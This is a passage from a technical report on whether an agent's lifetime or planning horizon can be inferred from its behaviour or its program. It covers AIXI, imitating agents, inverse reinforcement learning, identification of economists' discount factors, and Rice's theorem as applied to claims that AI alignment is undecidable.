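Piunovskiy also finds that the turnpike theorem is weaker without discounting. His undiscounted version needs an additional condition and guarantees only that early decisions are among those with the best average reward per step. The contract and the job without it both average 2 in the long run, so this guarantee can't distinguish between them.

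An observer who watches for a finite time can therefore confirm mortality but not immortality if rewards are never negative and the immortal agent has a strictly preferred action at every point. If either condition fails, an observer who knows exactly how the immortal agent handles ties or infinite totals can sometimes confirm immortality.

### If the agent has to learn the environment

So far, the agent has known that a delayed reward would come, but an agent that has to learn this may doubt it. If it thinks the reward of 2 has a probability below 1/2, it takes the reward of 1 even if it is immortal. Experience can't remove the doubt directly, because no agent has seen a reward from a step beyond its lifetime. The AIXI formula contains no prediction for step m+1, since it weighs programs only by the percepts they produce up to step m.

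Taking the immediate reward is then weak evidence of mortality, while waiting is better evidence of a long life. If an agent gives up a guaranteed reward of 1 for one in step m+1, and expects nothing else from waiting, its lifetime must be greater than m, however confident it is that the later reward will come.

The observer can reduce the agent's doubts about a delayed reward by giving it rewards with the same delay earlier in its life. Suppose an agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps has, by step 900, often received rewards 200 steps after the actions that earned them. If the observer now offers it 1 immediately or 2 after 200 steps, the agent has good reason to expect the 2 to arrive at step 1,100. If it takes the 1, doubt that the 2 would arrive is a less likely explanation.

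But the agent has to experience these delays. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it doesn't take. So, like the agent at the cliff, an agent that always takes the immediate reward may never learn that the delayed reward is real. One remedy is to begin with a period in which every action leads to a delayed reward.

### A record and a whole policy

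An agent's lifetime may affect its policy without affecting its record. Suppose that in step 1 the agent can either take a reward of 3, which ends the game, or continue and choose between a reward of 1 in step 2 and a reward of 2 in step 1,001. Agents with lifetimes of 1,000 and 2,000 steps both take the 3, so their records are the same. Their policies still differ, because if they had continued, the shorter-lived agent would have taken the 1 and the other would have waited for the 2. An observer who can only watch will never see this difference, but one who controls the environment can reveal it by removing the reward of 3.

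Some questions can be decided from an agent's whole policy but not from any finite part of it. In the cashing-in environment, an immortal agent's policy is to wait after every history in which it has waited so far. Someone who knew all of these choices could conclude that the agent is immortal, but any finite number of them also fits a mortal agent.

### After the expected death

An agent may keep running after step m, because m determines only which rewards the agent counts, and its hardware may last longer. An agent that acts in step 1,001 can therefore have a lifetime of 1,000. In step m+1, the AIXI formula has no rewards left to add up and no longer determines an action. *Time Consistent Discounting* excludes this case by definition, because it requires an agent to give positive weight to at least one present or future step.

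The agent's next action depends on a rule that the formula doesn't contain. If the programmer treats an empty sum as 0, all actions tie, and an agent that breaks ties alphabetically repeats the same action forever. An observer could detect this by offering a reward for one action and then for another, because an agent that still counts rewards would switch and this one would not.

The programmer might instead give the agent a new lifetime of the same length. With a lifetime of 9, the agent in the earlier example practises its skill for four steps and performs for five. If its lifetime then restarts, it has a skill of 5 and another nine steps to plan for, so it practises for two more steps and performs for seven. No agent with a single fixed lifetime would return to practice after starting to perform, because practice becomes less worthwhile as the end approaches.

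An agent that is certain it will die at a particular time faces the same problem. If its model gives probability 0 to any percept after step m and a percept arrives anyway, Bayes' rule requires the agent to divide by zero. Martin and colleagues' definition of death doesn't cover this case, because the agent has received a percept. An agent that gave survival even a small probability would drop the hypothesis that it was going to die in step m and continue with the others.

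## Inferring a lifetime when the agent's beliefs and goals are unknown

The tests in the previous section work because the observer knows what the agent believes and wants. Without that knowledge, an observer who sees an agent refuse a delayed reward can't tell whether the agent's lifetime is too short, whether the agent doubts the reward will come, or whether it doesn't care about the reward.

### An immortal agent that expects nothing after step m

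Take a mortal agent with lifetime m and call its model of the world ν. To build an immortal agent that imitates it, we change the model only after step m. The new model ν* gives the first m percepts the same probabilities as ν, whatever the agent does, and then predicts reward 0 forever. If the immortal agent adds up all future rewards at full weight, a policy π is worth

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} E_{\nu^*}[r_k \mid \pi] = \sum_{k=1}^{m} E_{\nu}[r_k \mid \pi] + 0 + 0 + \dots$$

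to it, which is exactly what π is worth to the mortal agent. The same is true from any history of fewer than m steps onwards. The two agents therefore rank their actions identically after every such history, and they make the same choices if they break ties in the same way. (They also need the same rule for histories that their models had ruled out.) The true environment doesn't appear in this argument. It only determines which histories occur, so the agents act alike in every environment up to step m.

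For example, if this immortal agent is offered a reward of 1 now or 2 in step m+1, it takes the 1, as the mortal agent does, because it is sure the 2 will never come. By Theorem 5, we could equally describe it as expecting to die after step m.

A mortal agent can also imitate an immortal one. Suppose that after m steps, an immortal agent can never expect more than B further reward in total, where B is a whole number. A mortal agent with lifetime m+B will make the same first m choices if it has the same beliefs about those steps and expects to receive the immortal agent's remaining expected reward in equal instalments over its last B steps, whatever it does in them.

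### Discounting and short lookahead

These imitators have strange beliefs, but agents with correct beliefs and different horizons can also coincide in a particular environment. In the work-and-holiday environment, the immortal agent with γ = 0.99 behaves exactly like a mortal agent with lifetime 380:

| Steps of work s | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | Total reward, lifetime 380 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 80.24 | 324 |
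| 19 | 80.42 | 361 |
| 20 | 80.32 | 360 |

Both agents work for 19 steps and then take 361 steps of holiday, which ends in step 380. This behaviour fits both a fixed lifetime of between 343 and 381 steps and geometric discounting with any γ from 0.9895 to 0.9903, so what an observer concludes depends on which of the two they assume.

An agent that always looks 100 steps ahead has no last step either. After 9 steps of work, it can start a holiday worth 81, or work once more and still have 99 steps of a 100-step holiday in view, so it works. After 10 steps, a holiday is worth 100 and another step of work would leave only 99 steps of holiday in view, so it stops working. An agent with a lifetime of 110 steps also stops after 10, because that earns it 100, compared with 81 for stopping after 9 and 99 for stopping after 11.

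If the observer knows that the agents' beliefs are correct, it can use a second environment to tell the agents in each pair apart. At the start of its life, the agent with lifetime 380 chooses a reward of 2 after 100 steps over a reward of 1 now. The discounting agent takes the 1, because it values the later reward at only 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73. To distinguish the other pair, the observer can repeatedly offer 1 now or 2 after 50 steps. The agent that looks 100 steps ahead always waits, while the one with lifetime 110 stops waiting after step 60. But if the beliefs are unknown, an agent that distrusts promises about late steps could make any of these choices.

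### Universal priors that permit any behaviour

The model ν* rules out every environment that gives rewards after step m, whereas AIXI uses a universal prior, which gives every computable environment some weight. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that such imitations are still possible under a universal prior, because the weights may be very uneven. Two constructions use this unevenness. Both assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the discount weights have a finite sum.

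The indifference prior is the weighting mentioned earlier that leaves an AIXI with finite lifetime m indifferent between all actions. It comes from a universal machine U′ built for that m. If there are two actions, 0 and 1, each program for U′ is a key of m bits followed by a program p for an ordinary universal machine U. U′ runs p, but flips the agent's action in step k if the k-th bit of the key is 1. All $2^m$ keys have the same length and therefore the same weight. AIXI may learn from its percepts what its past actions did, but it has no information about the next bit of the key, so whichever action it takes, p is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1.

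AIXI's choices then depend only on how it breaks ties. The theorem no longer holds if the lifetime increases while U′ stays the same, because the key doesn't affect actions after step m. But the first m actions still don't affect AIXI's predictions, even of later percepts, so an agent with a longer lifetime is also indifferent during those steps. An observer who watches only the first m steps can therefore learn how the agent breaks ties, but nothing about its lifetime.

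The dogmatic prior doesn't need a finite lifetime. Choose a computable policy π, an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a number ε above 0. Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ for which the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one after every history that meets two conditions:

- The agent has followed π so far.
- The expected reward from continuing to follow π, calculated with ξ and expressed as a fraction of the maximum still possible, is greater than ε.

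Leike and Hutter construct ξ′ by adding an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever once it deviates. This environment has weight 1/2 and ξ has weight ε/2. While the agent follows π, both predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.01, AIXI remains 99% confident that deviating would eliminate all future reward. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, while following π is worth more than 0.01. The second condition concerns expected rewards, so past bad results matter only if they lower AIXI's expectations enough.

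Let π be the policy of an agent with lifetime 100. Over 100 steps, π is a finite table, so it is computable. An immortal AIXI that discounts geometrically expects some positive reward from π after each of the finitely many histories of that length, and we can choose ε below all these values. This immortal AIXI will then follow π for 100 steps in any environment. For AIXI with a finite lifetime m, a similar result covers every policy for the first m steps, including incomputable ones. A record of T steps is therefore compatible with every lifetime of at least T and with an immortal AIXI, because in each case some universal prior makes the recorded actions the only optimal ones.

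An observer who assumes an ordinary prior can misjudge the agent's lifetime. For example, a dogmatic AIXI may keep playing an inferior slot machine as long as it pays something on average, because it expects disaster if it tries another machine. The observer might instead conclude that the agent has too little time left for exploration to be worthwhile.

An observer who can override the agent's action may be able to refute its dogmatic belief. The punishing environment predicts reward 0 and one fixed observation after a deviation, so any other percept refutes it and AIXI continues with ξ. But a different prior could predict punishment only after a second deviation, which a single override wouldn't refute.

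Leike and Hutter consider both machines unnatural. We could try to exclude them by requiring a short program to translate between U′ and a reference machine U. The indifference prior needs m extra bits to run U's programs on U′, so the requirement would exclude it for long lifetimes. The dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits for ε = 0.01, and the reverse translation is also short if π is simple. The requirement therefore excludes dogmas about complicated policies but not one about always taking the same action. It also doesn't specify how to choose the reference machine.

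### When the agent's goals are unknown

AIXI receives its rewards as part of its percepts, so an observer who sees the percepts also sees what AIXI is trying to maximise. With people and many other agents, the observer sees only situations and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer rewards from such observations.

If the agent could have any reward function, its lifetime cannot be inferred even from its complete policy. For any policy π, suppose the agent gets reward 1 whenever it does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise. Then π is the best policy for every lifetime and discount factor.

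Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a given policy. They consider environments in which the next state depends only on the present state s and action a. For a discount factor γ, the policy is optimal exactly when the rewards have the form

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a)$$

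V can assign any number to each state. The penalty ζ is 0 for actions the policy takes and at least 0 for all others. Whatever state values we choose, the formula gives rewards under which the policy achieves those values and no other action does better. This works for every γ between 0 and 1, so we can't rule out any of these values of γ from the policy alone.

Knowing the horizon doesn't reveal the rewards either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents with known discount functions in environments where every episode ends after a bounded number of steps. One of these functions, bounded planning, gives weight 1 to rewards up to n steps away and 0 to later ones. The agents choose better actions more often but not always, so an observer can infer from their choice probabilities how much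 better one action is than another in the same state, but not how valuable the state itself is. Many reward functions therefore produce the same policy.

This ambiguity matters if the observer wants to know what the agent would do with a different horizon. Suppose one agent values rewards up to 10 steps away and another values rewards up to 20 steps away. Skalse and Abate prove that with at least 12 states, there is an environment in which every reward function can be replaced with another that leaves the first agent's behaviour unchanged but changes the second's. They extend the result to nearly all environments in their setting, but only for discount functions whose weights differ at a delay of one step. The extension excludes these two agents, because both give full weight to a reward one step away.

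An observer may also need to know how the agent deals with its own changes of mind. In an example by Skalse and Abate, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits has 30. The agent can also go home for a reward of 0, before or after buying. It discounts hyperbolically, dividing each reward by 1 plus its delay. At first the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, but once the agent has bought the membership, continuing is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A resolute agent sticks to its plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and goes home without buying.

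An undiscounted agent with a lifetime of 2 would also go home immediately, because the benefits come in step 3. With a lifetime of 3, it would buy the membership and exercise, like the resolute agent. Only the naive agent's behaviour rules out every fixed lifetime, since an agent with a consistent plan wouldn't pay for a membership it didn't plan to use.

### How economists identify discount factors

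Economists face the same problem when they try to estimate how much people care about the future. Suppose 73% of people in some situation choose to train for a better job. In a standard model, each option's value includes a random component with a known distribution, and the logarithm of the odds of training, here about 1, equals the difference in value between training and not training. Suppose later choices show that training raises the value of the next and final period by 2. If u is the immediate utility of training compared with not training, then

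$$1 = u + 2\gamma$$

This equation fits both people who ignore the future (γ = 0) and enjoy training (u = 1) and people who value the future fully (γ = 1) and dislike training (u = −1). In general, once the utility of one reference action is fixed, each discount factor has exactly one set of utilities that fits the data. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, attribute this result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

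An exclusion restriction can break this tie. It requires something that changes the future consequences of an action but not its immediate utility. Suppose that in a second situation training is equally pleasant but raises later value by only 1, and 62% choose it. The log odds are then about 0.5. Subtracting the two equations eliminates u and gives 1 − 0.5 = γ(2 − 1), so γ = 0.5.

With a longer future, the gain from training itself depends on γ, and the equation may have several solutions. In a three-state example by Abbring and Daljord, both 0.34 and 0.95 fit. The agent may care little about a large difference in its future, or a lot about a small one. Under mild conditions, they prove that only finitely many discount factors below any limit less than 1 can fit. They also give cases in which only one fits:

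- **Stopping and renewal:** Rust studied a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. Replacement resets the mileage to zero, so the future after it doesn't depend on how worn the old engine was. This makes the equation linear in γ. The observer must still assume that a bus costs the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable.
- **A known last period:** If utilities are the same in the last two periods, choices in the last one reveal them, because there is no future left to consider. Choices in the period before then reveal γ, provided the future affects them.

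The second case requires the observer to know when the last period is, but an observer doesn't know this when the agent's lifetime is unknown.

The best justification for an exclusion restriction is a rule that the observer can inspect. Abbring and Daljord describe a drug insurance scheme in which patients paid 25% of their costs between $275 and $2,510 a year, and 100% between $2,510 and $5,726. Within the 25% range, a prescription costs the patient the same today however much they have already spent. A patient who thinks ahead will still economise as they approach $2,510, while one who doesn't will cut back only once the price rises. The price schedule supports the restriction, but the observer must also assume that patients near the threshold need the drug as much as others do.

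No restriction helps if present choices don't affect the future. In another of their examples, firms decide whether to enter or leave a market. If entry and exit are free, a firm can simply maximise its profit in each period, so γ cannot be inferred from its choices. Likewise, an agent's lifetime cannot be inferred in environments where the greedy action is always best.

These methods also rely on knowing the distribution of the random component. According to Abbring and Daljord, Norets and Tang showed that if this distribution is almost unrestricted, every discount factor from 0 to 1 can fit the data. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) says that applied studies often also assume a particular formula for payoffs, which makes it unclear how much of the estimate comes from the exclusion restriction and how much from the formula.

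More flexible discounting makes estimation harder. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, consider people who discount geometrically but also multiply everything after the present by a present-bias factor. Two exclusion restrictions generally leave only finitely many possible pairs of discount factor and present-bias factor. But realistic amounts of data determine the product of the two factors much better than either one, because they play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking instead for people who reverse their preferences or pay to restrict their own later choices. An agent with a fixed lifetime would do neither if it knew its environment, so either behaviour could help an observer distinguish a moving horizon from a fixed lifetime.

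Even a precise estimate of γ doesn't show whether an agent expects to die, since γ may be its chance of surviving each step.

### Several agents with one goal

Another way to separate goals from horizons is to observe several agents that want the same thing. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, assume that a group of experts share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, doctors in an intensive care unit may all want their patients to recover but differ in how quickly they take them off ventilators. Each additional expert adds one equation per state-action pair, but only one unknown per state plus one discount factor. Adding experts therefore leaves fewer combinations of rewards and discount factors that fit their behaviour.

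Yao and colleagues tested this in three small artificial environments, trying discount factors in intervals of 0.01. With three experts, only the true discount factors fit the experts' behaviour. With two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors fit their behaviour under some reward function, and about 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. These tests used the experts' exact choice probabilities, which a real observer would have to estimate. One of their two practical algorithms ranked the experts correctly from short-sighted to far-sighted but didn't recover their exact discount factors.

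Copies of a single program plausibly share a goal if their designer has changed only the horizon. A shared goal is harder to assume for people who merely do the same job. Yao and colleagues leave open the case in which both goals and horizons vary.

A horizon that predicts behaviour well may also differ from the agent's own. Xu and colleagues find that when data are scarce, assuming a shorter horizon than the true one often produces better imitations of an expert. A longer horizon allows more possible policies, so the algorithm can fit noise in the data. One term in their bound on the resulting error contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which grows a hundredfold when the discount factor γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. They recommend learning the reward and the horizon together, and checking candidate horizons against held-out data. This method may be good for imitating an agent, but the horizon it selects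 could be much shorter than the agent's lifetime.

### Assumptions that are enough for a lifetime test

An observer doesn't need to know the agent's beliefs exactly to put an upper limit on its lifetime. Suppose the observer offers 0.01 now or 1 in step 1,001, and knows four things about the agent:

- It values these rewards as stated.
- It gives the later reward a probability of at least 0.1 if it waits.
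- It believes that the choice affects nothing else.
- It doesn't discount rewards within its lifetime.

If the agent's lifetime were longer than 1,000 steps, waiting would be worth at least 0.1 to it, ten times the immediate reward of 0.01. So if it takes the immediate reward, its lifetime is at most 1,000 steps. The fourth assumption can be weaker, because with γ of at least 0.999, waiting would still be worth at least 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.037, which is more than 0.01.

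These assumptions exclude the imitators described above. The immortal agent that expects nothing after step 1,000 assigns probability 0 to the later reward. A dogmatic AIXI believes that it would lose everything else if it made the wrong choice, and an agent rewarded for following π may not care about the offer.

The agent's choices alone can't justify the assumptions, because the imitators make the same choices. They can refute some assumptions, though. Abbring and Daljord show that their model fits any data unless it includes an exclusion restriction, in which case the data can contradict it. An assumption that survives such a test may still be false. Knowing how the agent's goals and beliefs arose gives better support. A designer who chose the reward signal knows what the agent values, and a trainer who has repeatedly kept promises over long delays has reason to think the agent expects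 the next one to be kept.

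## What Rice's theorem shows about an agent's expected lifetime

A designer could also give an observer the agent's program. The four-step argument in the first section ended with the claim that, by Rice's theorem, the observer could not learn the agent's lifetime from the program alone.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $\varphi_p$ be the partial function that program p computes, and let P be any property of such functions. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if at least one computable partial function has P and at least one lacks it, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program p and always determine correctly whether $\varphi_p$ has P.

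The proof turns any such procedure into a solution of the halting problem. Consider the empty function, which a program computes if it loops forever on every input, and suppose first that it lacks P. Some other program q computes a function that has P. To find out whether a program p stops on an input w, we write a new program r, which does the following with its own input y:

1. Run p on w and ignore the result.
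2. If p stops, run q on y and output whatever q outputs.

If p stops on w, then r computes the same function as q, which has P. If p doesn't stop, r never reaches its second step, so it computes the empty function, which lacks P. A procedure that could decide whether $\varphi_r$ has P could therefore decide whether p stops on w, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this in every case. If the empty function has P, we choose a q whose function lacks P, and the same construction works with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped.

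We can write r without knowing whether p stops, and nobody has to run it. The theorem does have several conditions:

- The subject is a program, and the procedure has its text.
- The procedure must be right about every program, including those that never output anything.
- The property is extensional, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it.
- The property is non-trivial, so some computable partial functions have it and others don't.

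### Beliefs inside the program

If "belief in mortality" refers to something inside the program, the property is not extensional, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. By Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues, an agent that expects its percepts to end can have the same policy as one that expects reward 0 forever. Counting only the first as believing in its own death therefore distinguishes between programs that compute the same function.

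No procedure can determine for every program whether it both contains the line "lifetime = 1000" and outputs an action after every history. A text search can check only the first condition. If a procedure could check both, we could use it to determine whether any given program always acts, by first adding the line to the program as a comment, which doesn't change what the program does. Rice's theorem rules this out because always acting is a non-trivial extensional property.

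In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Matthew Fox calls extensional traits "semantic" and all others "syntactic". He gives having n states and always halting as an example of an undecidable syntactic trait. His proof assumes that if there is a procedure for each n, a single procedure works for all n, which doesn't follow. His conclusion that some syntactic traits are undecidable is still correct, as the example with the comment shows.

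### Beliefs that behaviour settles

Suppose instead that an agent counts as mortal if its policy is one that a mortal agent would have. This property is extensional, but unless we also fix the agents' goals and beliefs, it is trivial among agents that always act. As the previous section showed, for any policy and any lifetime, some reward function makes that policy the best one. A mortal agent could therefore have any policy, and so could an immortal agent.

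We can get a property that is both extensional and non-trivial by fixing the environment and the rewards. In the work-and-holiday environment, we can say that an agent acts as a mortal agent if it works for at least one step and later starts its holiday. Some programs do this and others don't, and whether a program does depends only on the function it computes. Rice's theorem therefore applies, so no procedure can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether it acts as a mortal agent. On this reading, the last step of the argument is correct.

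Rice's theorem limits people who read an agent's program, not people who watch its behaviour. An observer has a different problem, because any finite record of continued work also fits a mortal agent with a longer lifetime. More computing power would not help with that. Even a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that always answers correctly whether a given program stops, would help only the reader, who could ask it about a program that runs the agent in the environment and stops when the holiday starts. The observer has no program to ask about and would still have to wait.

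### Agents that always act

The proof of Rice's theorem depends on programs that never output anything. If p doesn't stop, r never acts, so it isn't an agent in the usual sense. If we restrict the question to programs that output an action after every history, this proof fails, and some non-trivial extensional properties become decidable. For example, we can decide whether a program's first action is 0 by running it on the empty history, because it is certain to output an action.

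The same method works for any property that depends only on the agent's actions in the first T steps, because with finitely many actions and percepts there are only finitely many histories of that length. For example, suppose we know that an agent believes an offer of a reward of 1 now or 2 at step 1,001, weights all rewards within its lifetime equally and expects nothing else to depend on the choice. We can then find out whether its lifetime is at least 1,001 steps by running its program on this choice.

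We need to know beforehand that the program always acts. No procedure can determine this for every program, so we have to learn it another way, such as from the programming language. One reply in the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* mentions languages such as Coq, which accept a program only if an automatic check shows that it will stop. Such a check also rejects some programs that would stop.

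### An agent that works until a program stops

Whether an agent acts as a mortal agent is undecidable, even for agents that always act. The proof uses a construction original to this report.

For any program p that needs no input, we can define an agent $A_p$ in the work-and-holiday environment. In step t, the agent simulates the first t−1 steps of p. If p stops within those steps, the agent takes its holiday, and otherwise it works.

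Suppose p stops after s steps. $A_p$ then works for s steps and collects s² in reward, which is exactly what an agent with lifetime s² + s would do. For example, if p stops after 10 steps, $A_p$ behaves like an agent with lifetime 110. If p never stops, $A_p$ works forever, like Hutter's immortal agent. Therefore

$$A_p \text{ acts as a mortal agent} \iff p \text{ stops}$$

No procedure can decide for every $A_p$ whether it ever takes a holiday, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. But the property is semi-decidable, because we can run $A_p$ in the environment and see any holiday it takes. The simulation in step t is only t−1 steps long, so every agent of this kind always acts, and does so quickly.

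For example, let p be the program from the first section that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. $A_p$ is easy to write and we understand every line of it. But mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the agent will ever take a holiday.

No lifetime appears in $A_p$'s rule, but we can write a planner that acts in exactly the same way. It maximises its total reward up to step m, where m is s² + s and s is the number of steps after which p stops. If p never stops, the planner has no last step. Its choice between work and holiday in step t depends only on whether s is at least t, which it can check by simulating t−1 steps of p, so it never has to calculate its lifetime in advance. Even if we know that a program is a planner with correct beliefs and equally weighted rewards, we may therefore be unable to tell whether it has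 a last step.

In some other environments, no single method could make this planner's choices for every p. One is the earlier example of a worker who is offered a contract in step 1. Every mortal agent declines the contract, while an immortal agent that uses the overtaking criterion signs it. If a program made the right choice for every p, its choice in step 1 would show whether p stops.

### Why the theorem does not cover AIXI

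Rice's theorem concerns programs, and no program computes AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove this for every universal machine U if the agent always gives some weight to the future, as it does with geometric discounting. The proof is by contradiction. If a program computed AIXI's policy, a programmer could use it to build the following environment:

- As long as the agent does what the program outputs, the reward is 0.
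- Once the agent has done anything else, the reward is 1 in every later step.

This environment is computable, so AIXI's mixture gives it some positive weight w. By assumption AIXI does what the program outputs, so it receives only zeros and learns to expect almost nothing from continuing. Deviating would still be worth at least w times the maximum possible value, because every percept so far has been consistent with this environment, so its weight has not fallen. Once the expected value of continuing falls below that amount, AIXI must deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

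The argument applies even to the dogmatic AIXI in the previous section, which follows a computable policy as long as the policy's expected reward is high enough but need not do so afterwards. The 2015 version of the paper also states the theorem for finite lifetimes, where the program would have to accept any m as input. The 2017 version proves it only for agents that always give some weight to the future.

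How far AIXI is from being computable depends on the version. Leike and Hutter measure this with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the help that a program would need to solve them:

- **Level 1** ($\Delta^0_1$): an ordinary program outputs the correct answer and stops.
- **Level 2** ($\Delta^0_2$): the answer is limit-computable, so an ordinary program eventually settles on it but never signals this. Equivalently, a program with a halting oracle outputs the answer and stops.
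- **Level 3** ($\Delta^0_3$): a program with a halting oracle settles on the correct answer in the same way.
- **Level 4** ($\Delta^0_4$): the program needs a stronger oracle, which answers whether programs that use the first oracle will stop.

Each level includes the ones before it. The table shows the levels that are sufficient for the best action, and for an action within a small margin of the best:

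| Agent | Best action | Nearly best action |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, finite lifetime or discounting | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with the recursive value, finite lifetime or discounting | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with the iterative value, finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with the iterative value, discounting | 4 | 3 |

AIμ needs level 2 for the exact best action because the probabilities in μ may be numbers that a program can only approximate, and no approximation can confirm that two actions are equally good. If the probabilities and rewards are all fractions and the lifetime is finite, an ordinary program can find the best action exactly.

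With the recursive value, assuming that AIXI is mortal doesn't lower its level, which is the same for a finite lifetime as for discounting without a last step. The assumption does lower the level with the iterative value, where an unending horizon makes a reward count only if the history goes on forever.

These levels measure how hard it is to calculate an agent's actions, not how hard it is to find out its lifetime. Someone who has the definition of a finite-lifetime AIXI can read its lifetime, m, from that definition, even though no program can calculate all the actions it implies. A level-2 approximation of AIXI is a program, so Rice's theorem applies to the class of all programs that make such revisable guesses, but it has no implications for the particular program that approximates AIXI with lifetime 1,000.

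### Published arguments from the theorem

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues consider a model aligned if a judge function accepts its output for every input. Their proof sketch resembles the proof above, but it assumes that the new program is misaligned whenever p doesn't stop. In that case the program outputs nothing, so it arguably counts as aligned, since it never produces an output that the judge would reject. The result holds either way, but if such a program does count as aligned, proving it requires the version with the answers swapped.

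Melo and colleagues then argue that alignment becomes decidable if a model always halts. Their main example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. If its input has L bits, a checker can run it on all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge to each output. This takes about a million runs for 20-bit inputs and about $10^{301}$ for 1,000-bit inputs.

This works because the network always halts and has only finitely many possible inputs. They say more generally that making halting decidable also makes other non-trivial properties decidable, but $A_p$ is a counterexample if their claim covers agents that halt after choosing each action. $A_p$ always chooses its next action in finite time, but its history can grow forever. They recognise a related difficulty when they put a model inside a loop, since a program that always halts can become part of an agent that doesn't. Their remedy is a counter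 that forces the whole system to stop. If we know the maximum number of steps, we have only finitely many histories to check.

The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that a property of one fixed system with finite memory is decidable, but argues that no procedure can certify it for all finite hardware configurations. The argument rests on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no procedure can determine, for every sentence of a certain logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures.

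$A_p$ illustrates the difference. Suppose it runs on a computer with n bits of memory and keeps working if the simulation needs more than that. For any given p and n, we can determine whether $A_p$ ever takes a holiday. But no procedure can determine for every p whether it does so for some n, because such a procedure would also determine whether p stops.

Rice's theorem is about procedures that have to work for all programs, and a particular AGI is one program. The theorem therefore doesn't support the preprint's first corollary, that evaluating a non-trivial alignment property "of a Turing-complete AGI" (one able to run any program) is undecidable. Trakhtenbrot's theorem likewise concerns all sentences of the language and doesn't make the truth of any one of them undecidable.

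Gumbau Mezquita also considers programs that rewrite themselves. A fixed rule Φ turns each program into its successor, and the preprint considers whether the successor has property P if and only if the original does. If Φ depends only on the function that a program computes, whether this holds is an extensional property of the original. The preprint puts a further condition on Φ to ensure that this property is non-trivial, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

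A corollary makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can decide whether P will survive the rewriting, even when the original program is known to have P. The preprint's own example contradicts this. In that example, P is the property of having an output for every input, and Φ turns every program into one that has no output for any input except 0. No rewritten program has P, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct.

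The stronger claim is true for some other rewriting rules. We start with agents that we know act as mortal agents, and we number all programs that need no input. The rule Φ turns an agent that works for s steps before its holiday into $A_p$, where p is program number s. The successor acts as a mortal agent if and only if p stops. No procedure can determine this for every s, even though we know that all the original agents act as mortal agents.

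Fox argues in the opposite direction, against a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues that applied Rice's theorem to whether a machine is intelligent and whether it is contained. He replies that these traits probably depend on how a machine computes its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves. For instance, a contained machine must not write secrets into memory that others can read, even if it deletes them before it outputs anything. He also doubts that we would call ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question.

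He proves that any non-trivial trait that limits running time is syntactic, because we can always slow a program down without changing the function it computes. Rice's theorem alone therefore can't show that the trait is undecidable. This is correct, but a trait the theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable. For example, every $A_p$ belongs to the class of agents that need at most t−1 steps of simulation in step t, and even within this class we can't decide which $A_p$ act as mortal agents.

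Fox also gives a criterion for proving that a syntactic trait is undecidable. All the programs for at least one function must have the trait, and so must a finite, non-zero number of programs that have equivalents without it. This criterion is unlikely to help with beliefs inside a program. If one program has such a belief and an equivalent program lacks it, we can add comments to the first to get infinitely many such programs, which breaks the requirement that their number be finite.

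### Finite memory

Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question about holidays decidable in principle. Suppose a deterministic agent has n bits of memory and receives the same percept after every step of work. It has at most $2^n$ internal states, so after $2^n$ steps of work in a row it must have returned to an earlier state. From then on it repeats itself, so it will never take a holiday. An observer who knows n but doesn't have the program can therefore conclude after $2^n$ steps of work that the agent will work forever.

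The number of steps the check can take rises very quickly with n. With 80 bits, it takes up to about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ steps, which a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second could complete in two weeks. With a million bits, the maximum number of steps has 301,030 digits. Melo and colleagues give 80 bits as an example of a tractable case and a million bits as an example of an intractable one.

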